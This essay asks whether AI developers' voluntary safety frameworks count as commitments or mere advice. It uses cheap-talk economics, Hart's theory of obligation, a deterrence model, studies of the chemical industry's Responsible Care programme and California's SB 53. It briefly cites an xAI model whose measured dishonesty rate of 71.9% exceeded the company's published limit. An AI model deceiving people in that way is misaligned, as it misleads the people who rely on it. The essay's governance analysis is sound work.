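A framework with no stated consequence can be told apart from advice if its wording is definite enough for someone outside the company to show that the developer broke it, since a company can ignore its own advice without breaking a commitment. But outsiders have little reason to expect a self-interested developer to keep a promise it can break without penalty, and most studies of a similar scheme in the US chemical industry support that doubt.

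### Why a costless promise carries little information

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that a speaker can send without expense or penalty and that nobody can verify or enforce. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that when the speaker knows more than the listener and wants something different, the listener can learn less from cheap talk the further apart their interests are.

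Suppose the quality of a developer's safeguards lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the developer knows it. The public wants to trust the developer exactly as much as the safeguards deserve. The developer wants 0.1 more trust than that. If it could report any number, it would exaggerate, and the public would stop believing the numbers. But it can credibly choose between two messages, "weak" for anything below 0.3 and "strong" for anything above. The public responds with the average for each range, which is 0.15 for "weak" and 0.65 for "strong". A developer at exactly 0.3 wants trust of 0.4, which is equally far from both:

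0.4 − 0.15 = 0.65 − 0.4 = 0.25

A developer below 0.3 therefore does better by admitting weakness, because saying "strong" would bring it even more trust than it wants. If the developer wants b more trust than it deserves, the dividing line is at 0.5 − 2b. The line reaches zero when b is 0.25, and at that value or above, every developer says "strong" and the public learns nothing.

A framework is partly a promise about the future. If a careless developer can promise two weeks of testing as easily as a careful one, the promise doesn't help anyone tell them apart. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe a shared industry standard as a possible "smoke screen" because, without one, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, which would help outsiders identify the poor performers.

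Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) explains that a promise is believable when whoever made it has given up the freedom to back out easily. Schelling pointed out that a company benefits from being open to lawsuits, because otherwise nobody would lend it money or sign a contract with it. A developer that can rewrite its framework, interpret it and excuse its own breaches has given up very little of that freedom.

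### Obligations without penalties

The cheap talk argument explains why outsiders might not believe a promise, but it doesn't show that the developer never made one. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that someone can have an obligation without facing any punishment. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961), he imagined a gunman who demands a man's money. The man is obliged to hand it over, but nobody would say that he has an obligation to. By contrast, a man called up for military service still has an obligation to report even if he has fled the country and has no chance of being caught.

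Hart concluded that an obligation can't simply be a likelihood of punishment. When someone breaks a rule, the people who accept the rule have a reason to criticise or punish the offender, whether or not they do.

A commitment differs from advice even when neither has a stated consequence, because a developer can break a commitment. Suppose one developer writes that it recommends two weeks of outside testing, and another writes that it will not release a model without it. Both stop after six days, and neither suffers for it. Engineers at either company can complain that the decision was unwise, but only those at the second can also complain that their company broke its word. Similarly, critics could show that xAI had exceeded its own limit on dishonesty because the company had published a number. If xAI had written only that it valued honesty, a dishonesty rate of 71.9% would have been a poor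 result but not a breach.

However, Hart thought that only some rules create obligations. Rules of grammar and etiquette are real rules, but people rarely call them obligations. For Hart, the main difference is how insistently people demand that others follow the rule and how much pressure they put on those who don't. That pressure can be nothing more than criticism or the offender's own shame. He also listed keeping promises among the rules that people typically treat as obligations, so a safety promise starts with some standing as an obligation. If customers, staff and officials came to ignore every breach, safety frameworks would become more like etiquette.

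Philosophers disagree about whether a *legal* obligation needs a sanction behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nature of Law* (2001) describes Joseph Raz's objection that a cooperative community could have a legal system without enforcement. Kenneth Einar Himma, who builds on Hart's work, argues that citizens' legal obligations do depend on coercion, because they consist in the state authorising coercion against people who don't comply.

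On Himma's view, the authorisation matters even if the state rarely acts on it. SB 53 would therefore give a large developer a legal obligation to follow its framework even if California never sued anyone. A purely voluntary framework would create at most a moral obligation. None of these philosophers would require the developer to set its own penalty.

### When would a self-interested developer break its promise?

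A developer can have an obligation and still find it profitable to ignore it. In a simple model, a purely self-interested developer breaches its framework when:

gain > (chance of detection × chance of a sanction × size of the sanction) + reputational cost

The chance of a sanction here is the chance after someone has detected the breach. The reputational damage is an average that includes cases where nobody finds out.

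Suppose a developer could gain $3 million by stopping its two-week test after six days and releasing the model early. It estimates a 20% chance that outsiders will find out. If they do, it expects to lose $5 million of business, and there is a 50% chance that California will win the maximum penalty of $1 million. Its expected cost is:

(0.20 × 0.50 × $1 million) + (0.20 × $5 million) = $1.1 million

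The developer breaks its promise, since $3 million is more than $1.1 million. The table changes one variable at a time, by a factor of three where possible.

| Change | Gain | Expected cost | Does the developer breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3 million | $1.1 million | Yes |
| Chance of detection rises from 20% to 60% | $3 million | $3.3 million | No |
| Chance of a sanction rises from 50% to 100% | $3 million | $1.2 million | Yes |
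| Penalty rises from $1 million to $3 million | $3 million | $1.3 million | Yes |
| Lost business rises from $5 million to $15 million | $3 million | $3.1 million | No |
| Gain falls from $3 million to $1 million | $1 million | $1.1 million | No |

Detection has a large effect because it raises both the expected penalty and the expected loss of business. To deter this developer by raising the penalty alone, California would have to set it above $20 million.

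With no law, the expected cost would be $1 million, so the threat of a fine adds only $100,000. SB 53 may do more by protecting employees who report a breach. If that protection raised the chance of detection from 20% to 30%, the expected cost would rise to $1.65 million.

A consequence in the developer's own policy could also change the result, even if it isn't a fine. If the policy required the developer to withdraw the model until the testers had finished their remaining eight days, most of the gain from releasing early would disappear, and the developer would have little reason to cut the test short. A promise to take "appropriate" action has this effect only if executives expect the developer to choose something as severe as withdrawal.

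### What the model leaves out

The people who make a company's decisions can have different incentives from the company. The manager who stops the test may get the credit for an early launch, while the company pays any fine a year later. A fine large enough to deter the company might not deter that manager, but the risk of dismissal might. An engineer on the same project may refuse to sign off on the test because the company gave its word, without estimating anyone's chance of being caught. Hart called this acceptance of a rule the "internal" point of view, and a model of pure self-interest leaves it out.

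The model also assumes that the developer breaches its framework deliberately. Anthropic's three-day delay in 2024 seems to have resulted more from how it ran its tests than from any calculation about penalties. For lapses like that, a reminder system may help more than a larger fine.

Detecting a shortened test doesn't prove a breach. OpenAI published most of the relevant facts about GPT-5.3-Codex and still denied that it had broken its framework. Vague wording reduces the consequences a developer can expect from a breach, even when outsiders know exactly what happened. A developer can reduce them further by rewriting the promise before it applies.

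The formula's most important omission is the danger to everyone else. It gives the same result for a harmless model as for one that could help someone start an epidemic, unless the danger raises the chance of detection or the company's losses. If most of the harm would fall on strangers, a self-interested developer will take too little care unless someone outside the company makes it pay for that harm.

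### What happened in the chemical industry

The chemical industry has used a similar arrangement for much longer than AI developers have. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. In the United States, the share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main US trade association responded in 1989 by creating Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join.

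Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but it set no limits on pollution. Companies chose their own targets, assessed their own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never expelled one for failing to meet them.

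King and Lenox studied 3,606 US plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, using the reports of toxic emissions that plants had to file with the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same industry.

Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than other companies. This gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they were cautious about concluding that membership made companies worse, but more confident that it hadn't made them better.

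They also compared the years before and after the programme began. At companies outside the programme, the annual rate of improvement rose by 10.8 percentage points. The increase at members was 9.1 points smaller:

10.8 − 9.1 = 1.7 percentage points

One possible explanation is that membership protected companies from pressure, and that campaigners and officials turned their attention to companies that hadn't joined. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, give some evidence that such programmes protect reputations. They found that after the chemical industry set up its programme, an accident at one company did less harm to the others. This protection gives companies a good reason to join even if they don't intend to change anything.

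### Later studies and objections

The main objection to King and Lenox's study is that companies chose whether to join the programme. If companies that found it hard to cut pollution were the most eager to join, members would look bad even if the programme helped them. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, raised this problem and also criticised some of the production data, in which a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

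To deal with self-selection, the researchers looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For example, political pressure on a company's plant in New Jersey might persuade the company to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme too. The pressure in New Jersey shouldn't directly affect pollution in Louisiana, so any change there is better evidence of the programme's effect.

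Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013) published worse results for Responsible Care than King and Lenox had. It covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the plants studied was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase equalled roughly four years of reductions.

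The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. A different statistical method put the figure at 0.66 accidents, which would still save $180 million a year. This is the best evidence that a programme without penalties can change what companies do.

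The difference between the two results makes sense if companies respond to harm they suffer themselves. An explosion destroys the company's equipment, injures its staff and appears in the news, whereas routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. The researchers don't offer this explanation in their abstracts, but it fits the model of a self-interested developer.

Responsible Care made third-party certification compulsory in 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with other plants before and after the change, across 821 plants, and found no statistically detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. These results don't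 prove that certification achieved nothing, but they are a reason not to assume that an audit alone will change a company's conduct. An auditor who checks that a company has a pollution plan may have no reason to object to an unambitious one.

The trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, still relies on audits. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo them. It also reports that members' sulphur oxide emissions have fallen by 45% since 2017 and that their hazardous air pollutants have risen by 2%, while the number of facilities reporting those pollutants grew by 14%. Without a comparison with other companies, it is unclear how much of either change the programme caused.

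### When self-regulation works better

The US nuclear industry also regulates itself, through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and King and Lenox cite research describing it as highly successful. A government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, backs the institute. The institute has twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies than the chemical industry, and they competed less.

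Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when companies keep such commitments, using data on US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

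Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can build on a company's existing wish to behave well but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement". Their finding about threats also complicates the simple model in which a threat can only help, because a company may make a promise under threat only to make the threat go away.

Customers can apply pressure too. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied companies in China that were certified to international management standards. How closely these companies followed the standards depended partly on whether customers monitored them and were likely to punish lapses. King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes combine clear, impartial checks with pressure from campaign groups or the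 threat of regulation.

The wider research on voluntary pollution programmes is divided. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list some studies that found such programmes quite effective and others that found them useless or harmful.

### How far the evidence applies to AI developers

Under Responsible Care, as under the early safety frameworks, companies wrote their own targets, judged their own progress and hoped to protect a reputation they shared with competitors. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance, describes similar problems among AI developers, which can revise their commitments on their own and have reason to weaken their standards when a competitor does. It rates their voluntary commitments as failing on four of six measures and "strained" on the other two, partly because the companies have some real ability to correct themselves.

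The chemical industry studies measured whether Responsible Care members polluted less, not whether they kept particular promises. A company could follow the Responsible Care codes and still pollute more, because the codes set no pollution level. Some AI commitments are much more precise, such as xAI's limit on dishonesty or a promise of two weeks of testing, so the studies are better evidence about vague frameworks than about precise ones.

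These studies would also be hard to repeat for AI. King and Lenox could compare thousands of plants because US law required each one to report its emissions in the same way every year. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, and no equivalent measure of how much danger each one creates. Having few companies could make cooperation easier, as in the nuclear industry, but AI developers compete much harder than electricity companies did.

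The contrast between accidents and pollution may be the most useful lesson. A developer whose model weights are stolen loses a valuable asset, so it has its own reasons to keep a promise about security. A pathogen test mainly protects people outside the company. If AI developers behave like chemical companies, voluntary promises will work better for security than for pathogen tests, and the tests will need more outside enforcement.

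### A test for telling a commitment from advice

Five questions help to show whether a statement in a framework is a commitment, and how much weight it can bear:

1. Is there a named person or body with the duty to act?
2. Can an outsider decide that a breach occurred?
3. Must the company tell anyone about a breach?
4. Must it correct anything?
5. Does any outside body attach a cost?

The most important question for telling a commitment from advice is whether an outsider can determine that a breach occurred. Many frameworks rely on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls if-then commitments, so an outsider has to check both whether the model met the condition and whether the company did what it had promised. Both were public in the case of xAI's dishonesty limit. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was mostly about the condition, because OpenAI had no robust test for autonomy. If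 only the developer can tell whether the condition applies, outsiders will struggle to distinguish its promise from a plan it can drop whenever it likes.

The other questions are about how much the commitment is worth, and many frameworks would do badly on them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most of the twelve companies it assessed had no risk officer, board committee or team of internal auditors specifically in charge of AI safety. It also noted that a company with fewer public commitments may have better internal processes. That is a good reason not to treat the five questions as a measure of safety, since they cover only what outsiders can hold a company to.

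The table applies the questions to two frameworks. One is from an invented developer that promises two weeks of outside pathogen testing and publication of the result but doesn't say what follows a breach. The other is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which does state consequences. The last column treats this policy as Anthropic's legal framework under SB 53, although Anthropic actually meets its duties under that law through a separate document. The SB 53 columns also treat each framework as covering the subjects the law requires.

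| Question | Invented framework, no law | Invented framework under SB 53 | Anthropic's policy, no law | The same policy under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named duty-holder | Only the company | The company, by law | Responsible Scaling Officer, chief executive and board | The same people, with a legal duty on the company |
| Outsider can decide that a breach occurred | Anyone can form a view from the published result; nobody can rule on it | A court | Outside reviewers can form a view; the company interprets the policy | A court |
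| Someone must be told | No | Directors, if staff report it through the anonymous channel | The board, every quarter | The board, every quarter |
| Something must be corrected | No | Not specified | Yes, but the company decides what is proportional | Yes, and failing to do so may be a further violation |
| An outside body attaches a cost | No | Up to $1 million per violation | No | Up to $1 million per violation |

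Even without a law behind it, the invented framework is more than advice, because a reader who learned that testing had stopped after six days could show that the company broke its promise. But the framework passes only that part of the test, and the reader could do little except complain. Anthropic's policy does better because the company has promised to give its directors information and to correct a confirmed breach, though the final judgment is still made inside the company.

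SB 53 changes the result more for the invented framework than for Anthropic's. Because the law requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, a court can now rule on a promise that has no stated consequence, and breaking that promise may bring a penalty.

Under SB 53, failing to carry out a stated consequence can itself be a violation. If a developer's framework promises to investigate every report and correct every confirmed breach, a developer that shortened a test and then refused to investigate could face two violations. Without that promise, it would face only one. This gives company lawyers a reason to leave such promises out. SB 53 requires a framework to describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries it out, but not what must follow a breach. If the law required every large developer to commit to an investigation, notice to the board and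 a deadline for correction, no company could reduce its legal risk by leaving those commitments out.
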